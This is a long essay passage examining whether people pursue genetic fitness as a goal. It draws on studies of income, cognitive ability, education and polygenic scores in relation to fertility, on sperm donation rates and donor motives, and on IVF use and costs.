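Many older studies compared the number of children people had with their income in a single year, which can give the wrong answer. Income between 25 and 35 is a poor guide to lifetime income. A surgeon may earn less at 28 than an electrician of the same age, and far more at 50. Women's incomes often fall after a birth, so a well-paid woman can look poor while her children are young. Sweden's parental leave system also creates the opposite error. Payments depend on earlier earnings, so couples have a reason to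 earn as much as they can just before a birth, which makes high income look like a cause of it.

*Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* (Varas Enríquez, McKerracher and Montalva Rivera, 2022) reports that findings from countries that have completed the demographic transition differ by study method. Studies of people at a single point in time mostly find fewer children among those with more resources, while most good studies that follow people over time find more children among those with higher incomes. The paper itself studies 6,802 Chilean women born between 1961 and 1970, when Chile was still in the middle of the transition. Women of higher social position started having children later, had them closer together, stopped earlier and ended up with fewer.

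Sweden may therefore be ahead of other countries, or it may be unusual. Kolk reports that studies of the United States have consistently found a negative relation overall between income and number of children, while several Nordic studies find that people with higher current incomes are more likely to have a child in the following year. Kolk expects the positive relation to appear in other rich countries, but warns that it may look different outside Scandinavia, particularly for women.

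Subsidized nurseries and paid leave increasingly allowed Swedish women to combine a career with children. This fits an explanation Becker developed for the older, negative relation. Children take time, and an hour away from work costs a highly paid parent more, but that cost falls when someone else can look after the child. Kolk adds that small families first became fashionable among the elite, which the English wills also suggest. In Kolk's account, once everyone had adopted the fashion, the remaining difference was that richer people could better afford children.

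Differences in childlessness can also give richer men more children on average, even when rich fathers have no larger families than poor ones. If 35% of poor men and 10% of rich men have no children, and fathers in both groups average 2.2, then poor men average 1.4 children and rich men 2.0. von Rueden and Jaeggi cite several studies in which richer men in industrial societies have modestly more children, mainly because poorer men are more often childless. In Sweden, too, childless people had the lowest incomes, and income seemed to matter most for having a first or second child. But third and fourth children were also more common among Swedes with high incomes, so childlessness doesn't fully explain the pattern there.

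In the US General Social Survey, Kanazawa found a correlation of −0.02 between men's income and their number of children, after adjusting for age and current marital status. Adjusting for marital status hides much of the effect income might have, because richer men were far more likely to marry, and marriage is probably the main way a higher income leads to children.

Rich men who marry, have two children and stop are much more informative about whether people want descendants than poor men who never find a partner, because the rich men had the means and the opportunity to have more.

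Women in the Democratic Republic of the Congo average more than twice as many children as the richest Swedish men of recent cohorts, yet in both places richer people can have more children than their neighbours. Income differences within a country partly reflect who can best afford what most people there want, while income differences between countries go along with differences in schooling, child mortality, work and customs. In rich countries, births tend to rise in good economic times and fall in bad ones, so people seem to respond to money even where families have become smaller as wealth has grown over the long run.

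### The very rich

Little good data exists on how many children billionaires have. Vining's comparison of the Forbes 400 is about forty years old, and the top groups in the Swedish records contain few people, most of them much less wealthy than billionaires.

News stories about billionaires with very large families are anecdotes. Elon Musk has more than a dozen children, but reporters rarely write about a billionaire because he has two. One very large family also barely changes an average. If 399 people on a list of 400 had two children each and the other had 14, the average would be 2.03. These stories do show that a very rich man can have a large family if he wants one, which makes it more significant that most of the men in Vining's data did not have one.

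### How many children could the rich afford?

Rich Englishmen before 1780 may have had nearly as many children as they could with one wife, however many they wanted. If a third of their children died young, more than four survivors would mean more than six births, slightly more than women in rural France averaged without birth control.

Rich Swedes today have far fewer children than they could afford. Swedish men in the top income groups born in 1950 and 1960 averaged about 2.5 children, while Amish parents have about six without top incomes. The richest Swedes could pay for the food, bedrooms and childcare that six children require, and school and university are free in Sweden.

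The richest Swedish men in these cohorts had, on average, only about one more child than the poorest, and income may not have caused all of that difference.

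## Cognitive ability, education and number of children

If intelligence by itself led people to adopt fitness as a goal, people who reason better should have more children than others, at least where they are free to choose. Comparing cognitive ability with family size is therefore the most direct test of the intelligence claim. Researchers have been making this comparison for more than a century, so there is plenty of data, though most of the early researchers were motivated by eugenics.

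### Early studies and eugenics

Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics", and the statisticians Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher all studied whether less able people had more children. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* (Kolk and Barclay, 2017) attributes most early research to a fear that average ability would decline if they did. Eugenic movements used this fear to argue for forced sterilization, though no finding about average family sizes could justify it. Governments in the United States, Germany, Sweden and elsewhere sterilized people against their will.

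Much of the early evidence was also poor, because researchers usually tested schoolchildren and asked how many siblings they had, which left out adults with no children. Suppose half of low-scoring adults have four children and half have none, while all high-scoring adults have two. Both groups average two children. But the low scorers' children each have three siblings and the high scorers' children each have one, so a researcher who tests schoolchildren will conclude that less able people have larger families. When Higgins and colleagues counted each adult's children in 1962, including adults who had none, they found almost no relation between ability and number of children.

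### Fewer children in American studies

Later American studies compared people's cognitive test scores when they were young with the number of children they went on to have. Most found that higher scorers had slightly fewer.

One of the best samples comes from Wisconsin, where researchers recruited a random third of the state's final-year high school students in 1957. In *How Intelligence Affects Fertility* (1989), Retherford and Sewell compared the IQ scores of 4,316 of the men and 4,782 of the women, which are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, with the number of children they had by age 35. If every child's score were the average of its parents' scores, the next generation's mean would have been 0.8 points lower, after allowing for people who never finished high school. Women contributed almost five times as much to this difference as men.

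Nearly all of the effect of cognitive ability on number of children came through schooling. People with higher test scores stayed in education longer, and people who stayed longer had fewer children. Among people with the same amount of schooling, ability made little difference to how many children they had.

*The reproduction of intelligence* (Meisenberg, 2010) used a national survey that tested Americans aged 15 to 23 in 1980 and counted their children in 2004. Among 5,716 people, the correlation between test score and number of children was −0.17, so ability accounted for less than 3% of the variation in number of children. The relation was again stronger in women, and schooling and income explained part of the relation.

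Higher cognitive ability does not always go with fewer children. Retherford and Sewell describe a sample of 4,826 men, born between 1917 and 1925, whose scores on a 1943 Air Corps test had a slightly positive correlation (0.06) with their number of children. These men were starting families during the baby boom, when more successful people generally had more children, and all of them had scored at or above the median. Nevertheless, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023) report in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* that a 2018 systematic review concluded the negative relation in Western countries grew stronger over the twentieth century.

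### More children among Swedish and Norwegian men

Surveys and school samples tend to miss people with very low cognitive test scores. Sweden's military service tests largely avoid this problem because nearly every young man used to take them. In *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, Kolk and Barclay (2019) linked these test scores to birth records for 779,146 men and could follow almost all of them to age 50.

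Higher-scoring men had more children. Men in the lowest of nine score groups averaged 1.41 children, while the groups above the median averaged between 1.87 and 1.89. The pattern was similar across birth years and among men with the same level of education.

Kolk and Barclay then compared full brothers, who share their parents and most of their upbringing, and found that the relation was about twice as strong. The table shows how many more or fewer children men had than brothers with a middling score would be expected to have.

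| IQ score | Difference in number of children |
|---|---|
| Below 76 | −0.56 |
| 81–89 | −0.12 |
| About 100 | 0 |
| 111–119 | +0.06 |
| Above 126 | +0.09 |

Most of the difference is at the bottom of the scale, and much of it comes from childlessness. About a fifth of the men had no children, and men in the lowest group were roughly twice as likely to be childless as men with middle scores. Low scorers were also over-represented among fathers of five or more children, though such families were too rare to affect the averages much.

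Comparing brothers doesn't remove every other explanation. A childhood illness could lower one brother's score and make it harder for him to find a partner. About 2% of men came to the examination but did not take the ability test, probably because a disability made them unfit for service, and they averaged only one child.

Norway shows the same pattern over a longer period. Bratsberg and Rogeberg studied 953,692 men born between 1950 and 1981 and found a positive relation between cognitive ability and number of children. The relation hardly changed, although men's average number of children by age 40 fell from 1.9 to 1.5. High-scoring men had fewer children than before, as other men did. If ability made men want descendants, one would expect the ablest to have resisted the decline.

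The Scandinavian records also show that some of the American studies counted children too early. In Sweden the lowest-scoring fathers had their first child at 27.6 on average, and the highest-scoring at 31. Before 30, low scorers had twice as many children as the highest scorers, who overtook them only later. Retherford and Sewell stopped counting at 35. They estimated that this captured 93% of births, but more able people probably had a disproportionate share of the missing 7%. Meisenberg counted children when participants were 39 to 47, so early counting can't explain much of Meisenberg's result, especially for women.

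Neither country required women to take the tests, so the positive relation covers only men, for whom most studies find a weaker negative relation than for women. These records don't show whether Scandinavian women with higher cognitive ability had more or fewer children.

### Does schooling itself reduce births?

Education provides some of the missing evidence about women. Women with more schooling typically have fewer children, while men with more schooling have slightly more. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports this difference between the sexes and lists similar results from the Nordic countries and the United States. Kolk and Barclay note that the negative relation for women has since disappeared in Sweden.

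These comparisons don't show that schooling causes women to have fewer children. A girl who wants a large family may leave school early to start one, and a girl who becomes pregnant at 17 may have to leave.

Changes in schooling laws help to show whether education itself affects how many children people have. When a government raises the school-leaving age, girls born just after the cut-off date must stay in school longer than girls born just before it, but the two groups are otherwise much alike. Any difference in their number of children is probably due to the extra schooling. A rapid expansion of universities allows a similar comparison between people who reached 18 before and after it.

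Adamecz, Lovász and Vujić (2024), in *Beyond the Degree*, review studies of this kind. They find plenty of evidence that being in school makes teenage motherhood less likely, but the evidence on how many children women eventually have is inconclusive. The expansion of higher education in England and Wales around 1990 led women to postpone motherhood, but the study did not follow them to the end of their fertile years. A reform in Spain that improved women's economic opportunities delayed births without changing the number of children women eventually had. Another study found that going to college made women less likely to have any children, but that graduates who did become mothers had more children than other mothers.

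Such reforms provide evidence only about the people whose schooling they changed. An extra year of school at 15 may have little effect on how many children a woman eventually has, while training that lasts until she is 32 could have a much larger one.

Adamecz and colleagues also followed people born in Britain in 1970 until they were 46. Female graduates had fewer children than other women on average, but the whole difference came from women who were the first in their family to get a degree. They had 0.17 fewer children than graduates with a graduate parent, after adjusting for background and skills, and were more likely to be childless. Graduates with a graduate parent also started having children late, but caught up after 35 and had about as many children as women without degrees. Income, health and partnerships did not seem to explain the gap between the two groups of graduates, but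 attitudes to having children, self-esteem and whether their own mothers had worked explained part of it. The study is observational, but it suggests that a woman can spend years at university and still have a family of ordinary size.

### Genetic evidence

Researchers can also study the question through genes associated with education. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes how they find these genes. They measure millions of common genetic variants in many people and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with years of schooling. The associations are tiny. The first large study, published in 2013, tested about 125,000 people and found three variants, each of which explained about 0.02% of the differences in schooling between people. Later studies included up to three million people and found thousands of variants.

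A polygenic score adds up these small associations for one person:

S = Σ βⱼxⱼ, summed over all the variants,

where xⱼ is the number of copies of variant j that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and βⱼ is the variant's estimated association with schooling. A high score means that someone carries many variants that are more common among people with long educations. It is a weak guide to any individual.

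Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, calculated genetic scores for educational attainment for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. The scores explained 3.7% of the variation in schooling. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer.

The effect on the next generation is very small. Women in the sample averaged 2.84 children, and a child inherits half its genes from its mother, so mothers lowered the average score by

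½ × 0.084 / 2.84 = 0.015 standard deviations

per generation. The same calculation for fathers, who averaged 2.73 children, gives 0.010. After allowing for the fact that high scorers also had their children later, Kong and colleagues put the total decline at about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, equivalent to 0.04 IQ points. Variants that the score misses may be declining too, and if they behave in the same way the figure could be 0.3 points. Over much of the twentieth century, average test scores rose by about three points per decade, ten times as fast and in the opposite direction, presumably because living conditions and schooling had changed.

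The whole difference in family size between people with high and low scores came from children born to mothers of 21 or younger and fathers of 22 or younger. Apart from these births, high scorers had fewer children in their twenties and made up for it after 30. So they may have been better at avoiding early pregnancies, rather than wanting smaller families. Kong and colleagues suspect that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards. But someone who planned ahead in order to have many descendants would have good reason to start early.

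Schooling explained only part of the relation in Iceland. Among women with education records, adjusting for years of schooling reduced the difference from 0.097 children to 0.071. This does not fit well with the Wisconsin result, in which schooling explained almost all of the relation, although the Icelandic records sorted education into only four levels.

*Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (Beauchamp, 2016) estimated that selection was reducing education by about a month and a half per generation among people born between 1931 and 1953. The genetic sample was fairly small, with 3,416 women and 2,571 men. Beauchamp reached that estimate by extrapolating from the measured genetic score to all the genetic influences on education. The change in the score alone was equivalent to only about a week of schooling.

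The largest study, *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022), examined 33 polygenic scores, for traits ranging from education to body mass, in about 350,000 people in Britain old enough to have finished having children. People whose scores predicted more education, higher earnings and better health generally had fewer children. These links were strongest among people with low incomes, little education or no partner at home, and often weak or absent among others. For the typical score, schooling explained about a quarter of the link.

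A child's polygenic score is partly a sign of what kind of home the child had, as well as of inborn ability. Parents who pass on genes also provide a home, and well-educated parents may provide one with more books and more help with homework. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* studied 1,095 children together with both parents. The association between a child's score and achievement at 16 fell by about a third after adjusting for the parents' scores. Such indirect effects make it much harder to conclude that ability causes people to have fewer children, though they don't change whether a variant is becoming rarer, which depends only on who has children.

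### High wages and the wish for children

A very able woman may want children as much as anyone else and still have fewer, because of the opportunity cost that Becker pointed to, the pay lost to childcare. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui use a simple version of this theory to explain their results. Each child takes up a share b of a parent's working time, so someone with full-time pay W and N children has an income of Y = (1 − bN)W. The person values both income and children:

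U = u(Y) + aN

Here a is the strength of the wish for children, and u(Y) is the value of income, which rises more slowly the richer the person is. A rise in pay changes the appeal of another child by

−b·u′(Y) − bY·u″(Y)

where u′ is the value of one more pound and u″ is how fast that value changes as income grows. The first term is negative, because time spent on a child now costs more in lost pay. The second is positive, because u″ is negative and a richer person misses the lost pay less. If the value of an extra pound halves whenever income doubles, the two terms cancel and pay makes no difference. If it falls more slowly than that, better-paid people have fewer children, even though everyone wants children equally.

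Ability could therefore be negatively related to family size without affecting what people want. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui considered whether people with some scores want children more than others do. They rejected the idea because their model predicts that such differences should matter most among people with high earning power, whereas the relations they found were strongest among the poor. But *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (2024) tested four of the model's predictions and confirmed only two. Relations were stronger among low-income and unmarried parents, as predicted, but not among younger or less educated ones.

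Opportunity costs are a much weaker excuse for someone whose only goal is descendants. Such a person would value income only for the children it could support. If each child costs c in money as well as a share b of working time, and the parent spends everything on children, the number they can afford is

N = W / (c + bW)

which always rises with pay. Suppose a child costs $10,000 a year and a tenth of the parent's working time. On $50,000 a year the parent can afford 3.3 children, and on $100,000 five. Higher pay makes time more expensive, but it never reduces the number of children. It can do so only for people who also want money for other things. Opportunity costs can therefore explain why able people have fewer children, but only by assuming that they have goals besides fitness.

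Long education is a better explanation, because it uses up fertile years. A woman who wanted many descendants might train until 32, wrongly expecting to have plenty of time afterwards. But able people would presumably make that mistake less often than others, since the facts about age and fertility are easy to look up.

Kolk and Barclay think the positive relation among Scandinavian men probably arises because able men earn more and attract partners more easily, which helps them have the two or three children that most people want. This would explain why family size rises steeply from very low scores to average ones, a range in which finding a partner is probably the main obstacle, and then almost levels off. If understanding the world better made men want more descendants, the ablest should have had many more children than men with average scores, but they had only a tenth of a child more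 than brothers with average scores, and still fewer than two in all.

None of these studies measured how many descendants people wanted, and a test of vocabulary and logical puzzles doesn't measure whether someone understands evolution. The results are good evidence against a strong tendency for able people to pursue fitness, but a weak tendency could easily go undetected, especially among women, who lose the most working time to children. A fairer test would be whether able people are more likely to use a way of having more children that takes almost none of their time or money.

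## Sperm donation as a nearly free way to have children

Sperm donation lets a man have children while spending almost no money and little time. Other people carry, raise and pay for the child, so a donor doesn't have to choose between having more children and investing more in each. Yet few men donate. Quillette's *Sage of Sex and Psyche* (2025), a tribute to the anthropologist Donald Symons, remarks that sperm banks "are not plagued by reverse embezzlement", meaning that nobody tries to secretly add extra sperm.

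Men who wanted as many descendants as possible would compete to donate to sperm banks. But donation isn't quite free, banks reject many applicants, and only a limited number of women want donor sperm.

### What a donor has to do

An applicant to Cryos International, a large Danish sperm bank, starts with an online form. He then gives a semen sample, which the laboratory freezes and thaws to see how many sperm survive. If enough do, he fills in a long medical questionnaire, sees a doctor, has a psychological interview with a nurse, and gives blood and urine for tests. The bank rejects applicants who have paid for sex or who have a close relative with Huntington's disease. After acceptance he keeps returning for infection tests, because the bank releases his frozen sperm only when later results are clear.

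The visits are the main burden. *The Morality of Sperm Donation*, a web essay that collects accounts of the process, describes contracts for one or two samples a week over at least six months, with two or three days of abstinence before each. Weekly two-hour trips for six months would take about 52 hours. The donor also has to plan sex around the appointments, which a partner may dislike.

Cryos paid about €65–70 per ejaculate in 2018 and 2019, and only for samples it could release. British clinics may cover only reasonable expenses, which in 2019 meant £35 a visit.

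A man who donates through a licensed British clinic is not the child's legal father and owes no child maintenance. If he makes a private arrangement, he may be the legal father, and a written agreement with the mother does not protect him. According to *Trends in egg, sperm and embryo donation 2020* (2022), a report by the British fertility regulator HFEA, anyone conceived from a donation made since April 2005 can usually learn the donor's name and last known address at 18, and clinics should use one donor for no more than ten families. This limit does not cover the use of his sperm abroad.

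### How many applicants become donors?

*An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men applying to be sperm donors…* (Pacey, Pennings et al., 2023) followed everyone who applied to the sperm bank Cryos in Denmark and the United States in 2018 and 2019. Cryos could release sperm from only 444 of the men, or 3.79%.

| Stage | Men who reached it | Turned down | Withdrew or stopped responding |
|---|---|---|---|
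| Online application | 11,712 | 1,372 | 4,230 |
| Semen test | 5,996 | 1,312 | 25 |
| Medical questionnaire | 4,659 | 1,782 | 2,042 |
| Medical consultation | 835 | 82 | 12 |
| Genetic and infection tests | 741 | 135 | 2 |
| First donations | 604 | 40 | 120 |
| Sperm released for use | 444 | – | – |

Another 114 men went on a waiting list after applying. More than half of all applicants, 54.91%, withdrew or stopped responding, so the 3.79% badly understates the chances of a man who keeps going. A better estimate leaves out the dropouts at each stage and multiplies the shares of the remaining men who passed:

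0.81 × 0.78 × 0.32 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.92 = 0.14

That is about one in seven, assuming the dropouts would have passed as often as the men who stayed. The true share is probably lower, since some must have abandoned the questionnaire when they saw a question that would disqualify them.

Cryos accepted 6.53% of Danish applicants but only 1.03% of Americans, although it used the same procedures in both countries. Nearly 95% of the Danish dropouts left before the semen test. More than half of the American dropouts left after passing it, and Pacey and colleagues suggest that some of these men may only have wanted a free fertility check. All the researchers either worked for Cryos or sat on its advisory committee, but a clinic in the north-east of England had a similar acceptance rate of 3.63%. A Chinese sperm bank reported a rate of 23%, partly because its figures left out men who had failed the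 basic requirements.

These are poor odds, but failing costs little. A man whose sperm do not survive freezing has lost an afternoon.

### Four children each, or almost none

HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026) reports that about 800 new sperm donors registered in the UK in 2024, and 57% of them were men abroad whose sperm British clinics had imported. The number of new donors within the UK has stayed at 300 to 400 a year for a decade.

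About 21,400 babies were born from IVF in 2024, 13% of them from the patient's own eggs and donor sperm. Another 760 came from donor insemination, which places sperm in the womb without IVF. The average is therefore

(0.13 × 21,400 + 760) / 800 = 3,540 / 800 = 4.4 children per new donor

The calculation compares one year's births with one year's new donors. Clinics may use a man's sperm for years, so the result is reliable only if both numbers are fairly steady. The calculation also omits children born elsewhere. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* quotes a press report that the average Cryos donor can expect about 25 children.

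Even four children through donation would triple the total for a man who already had two, and would take about twelve hours of his time per child. A determined applicant with a one-in-seven chance of being accepted by the sperm bank can therefore expect about 0.6 additional children on average, which is more than most government baby bonuses have achieved.

But the gain is available only because so few men want it. UK donors must be between 18 and 45, according to the University of Sheffield's *Less than four in 100 men accepted to be sperm donors*, and Britain has roughly 12 million men of that age. If 1% of them became donors at once, there would be 120,000 donors for 3,540 births a year, or one child a year for every 34 donors.

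The long-run figure is less extreme, because a man needs to donate during only one part of his life. About 400,000 men in Britain turn 18 each year. If 1% of every year group eventually donated, there would be 4,000 new donors a year, with an average of about 0.9 children each. At 10%, the average would be 0.09. If every man offered to donate, nearly all would find no recipients, so they can't all be passing up four children.

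That does not explain why donor places go unfilled. At 350 new donors a year, only about one British man in 1,100 ever donates through a British clinic, and clinics import sperm to make up the difference. If even a few per cent of men had wanted descendants badly, they would have filled the places long ago and some would now be offering to pay for one, whereas Cryos pays its donors. Britain opened a government-funded National Sperm Bank in 2014, which recruited eight donors and closed in less than two years.

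Demand is larger outside clinics, though hard to measure. PET, a British fertility and genetics charity, reports research that counted 343,422 active users on 52 English-language platforms for private donation. Licensed British clinics carried out about 5,500 insemination cycles in 2023. One reason people look outside clinics is that a single vial of sperm from the official system costs around £1,000. Willows (2026), in *Risk Assessment*, describes informal donation as a growing practice in the UK.

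Men offering sperm seem to be less scarce online than in clinics. *A comparison of the characteristics, motivations, preferences and expectations of men donating sperm…* (Graham, Freeman and Jadva, 2019) used a survey of 400 men who had registered as donors on the British website Pride Angel. Only 70 of them had conceived a child by donating. Almost half of the others said they would prefer to donate by having sex, so many of them may have been looking for sex. Among the 70 whom women had chosen, 94% had used artificial insemination.

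### Did the end of anonymity cause the shortage?

Britain's shortage might reflect the law rather than men's wishes, since donors lost their anonymity in 2005. Before the change, more than half of 43 British donors told researchers they would stop donating. But Graham and colleagues report that donor numbers dipped briefly and then rose fast.

The timing of births is also evidence against blaming the law. Births from donor sperm had already fallen from almost 2,400 in 1994 to about 900 in 2006. The HFEA attributes the decline to a new technique, injecting a single sperm into an egg, which let men with poor sperm have their own genetic children. After 2006 births from donor sperm more than tripled, to over 2,800 in 2019, mainly because more single women and female couples had treatment. The number of new British donors stayed at about 400 a year from 2012, so demand outgrew supply. The figures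 can't show whether there would have been more donors with anonymity.

Surveys suggest that losing anonymity might deter donors. In *Motivational stimuli to donate sperm among non-donor students* (2023), Ronen, Kedem and colleagues asked 93 male students in Tel Aviv to rate their willingness to donate from 1 to 5. The average was 2.8 for paid anonymous donation and 1.75 for donation under their own names, even with extra pay. Local donors in Israel are still anonymous, and The Jerusalem Post's *Sperm donor anonymity survives High Court challenge* reports that the country's High Court left the rule in place. However, a cousin's home DNA test can now identify a donor despite the rule.

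Donors' attitudes toward being identified can also soften. Among the donors whom Cryos accepted, 27% of those who had first chosen to stay anonymous later agreed to let their children identify them, while 11% switched the other way. Cryos paid identifiable donors more, which accounts for part of the change.

### Why men donate, and why they don't

Many donors care about passing on their genes. Graham and colleagues compared the 70 successful online donors with 168 men from the London Sperm Bank. Both groups gave "to pass on my genes" a median importance of 4 out of 5, below helping others, which got 5. Payment got a median of 3 from the sperm bank donors and 1 from the online donors. Only 29% of the London donors whom the researchers contacted replied, and the men who cared most about their donation may have been the most likely to reply.

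Thirup, Skytte and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor*, interviewed 19 Danish men whom the sperm bank Cryos had turned down. Nine had applied mainly to pass on their genes. Some had nearly given up on having children of their own, and one red-haired man felt a duty to keep red hair from dying out. Ten of the 19 were very disappointed to be rejected. In *Experiences and attitudes of Danish men who were sperm donors…*, many former donors recalled donating because it was an easy student job close to home and because they wanted to help childless people.

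Several of the men Thirup and colleagues interviewed were curious whether somebody might come looking for them in 18 years, but one or two children would satisfy that curiosity as well as twenty.

Donors are also a tiny, self-selected group, so men who have not donated are a better guide to what most men want. Ronen and colleagues asked such men in Tel Aviv to rate five incentives for donating. Passing on genes rated lowest, at 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for money and 3.4 for helping others. The strongest deterrents were losing anonymity (4.0), later regret (3.8) and harm to a future relationship (3.7).

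Whyte, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Reasons Why Men and Women Do Not Donate Gametes*, asked Australians why they had never donated and sorted the written answers into themes. An answer could fit several themes. These are the most relevant results for the 346 men.

| Theme | Share of men |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 34% |
| Lacked information | 27% |
| Wanted control over who used the sperm or what happened afterwards | 23% |
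| Refused on principle | 15% |
| Concerns about their own fertility or finishing their family first | 12% |
| Found it strange or socially unacceptable | 9% |
| Would donate only to relatives or others close to them | 8% |
| Were ineligible | 4% |

About 62% of the men gave some condition under which they might donate, and one 33-year-old explained, "Nobody asked me". The researchers recruited through Facebook, so the exact percentages may not hold for Australian men in general.

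Students in Austria were similarly open to donating. *Worlds apart or two sides of the same coin?* (Flatscher-Thöni, Böttcher and colleagues, 2020) found that 39% of 176 men would consider it at some point. Those men rated passing on their genes as a motive at an average of 3.5 out of 6, compared with 2.8 among men who were unsure. The motive exists and may make some men more willing, but saying yes on a questionnaire is much easier than visiting a clinic every week for six months.

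Donation could also have provided the fairer test of whether able people pursue descendants more than others do. Of the London donors who answered the survey, 82% had a university degree, but this may reflect whom banks and their customers choose more than who wants descendants. Sperm banks often recruit near universities, and *The Morality of Sperm Donation* quotes a 2001 account of a Californian bank that took only graduates and students on four-year courses. In any case, there are so few British donors a year that almost no able men donate either.

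### Men with a hundred children

A few men have fathered children through sperm donation on a scale comparable to Moulay Ismail's. *The Dutchman with 550 kids, Telegram's founder with 100* (Stadtmauer, 2026) describes the two men in its title and several others. *We have to stop this man* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that another Dutchman, aged 43, has at least 121 children and is still donating.

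Having many children does not by itself show that a man wanted them. A donor may be paid for his samples and learn years later that the bank sold them widely. The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits* reports that Cryos sent one Danish donor's sperm, which carried a probably harmful gene variant, to 24 countries. In Belgium alone, 39 families had 53 children from it. Some American donors were shocked to find that they had more than 200 children.

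The 43-year-old Dutchman is a much better counterexample. He donated to several sperm banks but now works mainly online, where he approaches women directly and avoids the limits on licensed clinics. Someone whose goal was to have descendants would behave much like this, switching to another route when the first ran out. Of the 70 successful online donors whom Graham and colleagues studied, 62 had donated more than once or through another channel. But their highest-rated motive was helping others, and some prolific donors may mainly enjoy the gratitude, the attention or the sex.

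Some men who worked in fertility clinics secretly used their own sperm to father patients' children. Bertold Wiesner, a biologist at a London clinic in the mid-twentieth century, may have fathered between 300 and 600. *The Morality of Sperm Donation* also lists a Dutch doctor with at least 49 children by his patients and an American whose use of his own sperm had come to light in more than 36 cases by 2018. These men had many patients hoping to conceive and could act in secret, so their behaviour is consistent with a desire for descendants. It is also consistent with laziness, vanity or a wish to keep success rates up when no other donor was available. Most fertility doctors had the same opportunity but, as far as anyone knows, did not take it.

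Regulators are now trying to prevent donors from having so many children. In August 2026 the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology recommended a common European limit on children per donor and a shared register, according to B.T.'s *Europæisk organisation anbefaler fælles grænse for børn per donor* (2026). Hole reports in *Sædbank-skandalen* (2026) that Norway wants an international limit on families per donor, after a police complaint against a Danish sperm bank in a case involving 81 donors. In Britain the HFEA has warned about serial donors who advertise online. One of them, Robert Albon, later sought parental responsibility for children he had fathered.

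Limits like these would cap how many children a law-abiding donor can have, but they do little to explain why other men don't donate, because even a donor limited to ten families could have children in far more families than most men ever will.

The web post *Deprecated*, whose title marks it as superseded, argued that a minority of people plan their lives around the number and quality of their offspring. The most persistent donors make that believable. They are exceptions to the goal claim if it is about every human being, but a few dozen known cases among hundreds of millions of men hardly weaken it as a claim about people in general.

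### Could men want descendants and still refuse?

A man who wanted descendants would at some point search for how to have more of them, just as a man who wants a house finds out about mortgages. Sperm banks are easy to find, so ignorance, the most common excuse for not donating, is a weak one. If a third of men have never thought about donating, that is evidence that they do not have the goal of leaving more descendants.

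The low odds of acceptance explain why a man isn't a donor if he has applied and been rejected, or if he knows of a condition that rules him out. Other men can't know whether they would be accepted until they apply, and the first steps cost almost nothing.

Stigma and family trouble are more serious objections, because they mean donation has greater downsides than it appears to. A student may reasonably fear that a future wife will mind. But if he had four extra children by donating, he would still have more descendants even if he lost a marriage and the two children he would have had in it. A man who refuses for the sake of his marriage may still want descendants to some degree, but he is not trying to have as many as he can.

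Some men worry about children they will never meet and can't protect. That is a good reason to refuse to donate, but it comes from caring how children fare, which is a different goal from having more of them. A man who wanted only descendants would have little to worry about in a country where nearly every child survives, especially since the mothers have gone to great trouble and expense to conceive.

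Our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection could not have given men an urge to visit one. This explains why men lack the urge, but it is no defence of the idea that they have fitness as a goal. A man with that goal would see that donating sperm serves it, just as people who want money see the use of stock exchanges, which our ancestors also lacked.

The husband in our couple is still young enough to donate sperm, though he has probably never considered it. If he turned down a third child because of the cost, the sleepless nights or his wife's career, those reasons wouldn't stop him from donating one evening a week for six months. He would need to talk to his wife, and in about twenty years he might get a letter from a child conceived from his donation.

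## Paying for a genetically related child

Some men who would never donate sperm spend months of income to have one child with their wives. Their wives go through injections, surgery and repeated disappointment, even though some of these couples could more easily have had a baby with donor eggs or sperm. These couples clearly care about something close to genetic descent, which counts against the claim that people do not have fitness as a goal.

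### How the treatments work

In IVF (in vitro fertilization), a woman injects hormones so that several eggs ripen at once. A doctor collects the eggs with a needle, the lab fertilizes them, and a few days later the doctor places an embryo in the womb. The clinic can freeze any remaining embryos for later attempts. A woman can also freeze unfertilized eggs and use them years later. If one partner has no usable eggs or sperm, a donor can supply them, and the child is genetically related only to the other partner. In surrogacy, another woman carries the pregnancy, usually with an embryo made from someone else's egg.

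IVF accounted for 3.2% of UK births in 2024, according to HFEA. In 81% of IVF births, the egg came from the patient and the sperm from her partner. Most of the others involved the patient's own eggs and donor sperm, and 5% of all IVF births involved donor eggs and the partner's sperm. In about 99% of IVF births, at least one intended parent was therefore a genetic parent. Many of the patients who used donor sperm were single women or female couples, who had no partner's sperm, so opposite-sex couples gave up a genetic tie even less often than IVF patients overall. Surrogacy is rare, with about 230 to 250 surrogates having IVF in the UK each year.

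American clinics reported 100,158 IVF babies from 449,772 treatment cycles in 2024, according to ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026). ESHRE's *ART Fact Sheet* (2025) gives 769,977 babies worldwide in a year, but the registers behind that figure cover only about three-quarters of treatments, so the true number is probably around a million. Lyne's *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (2025) reports an estimate of 13 to 17 million IVF babies between 1978 and 2024.

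### What one birth costs

The average cost of a birth is the price of a cycle divided by the chance that the cycle leads to a live birth. Bögl, Moshfegh and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Infertility*, put the Swedish price at about $3,250 a cycle in 2022 dollars. The chance of a birth from each cycle started is about 30% for a woman of 35 and 15% for a woman of 40, according to Georgina Chambers, an author of the worldwide estimate that Lyne reports. The cost per birth is therefore

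3,250 / 0.30 = about $10,800 at 35

3,250 / 0.15 = about $21,700 at 40

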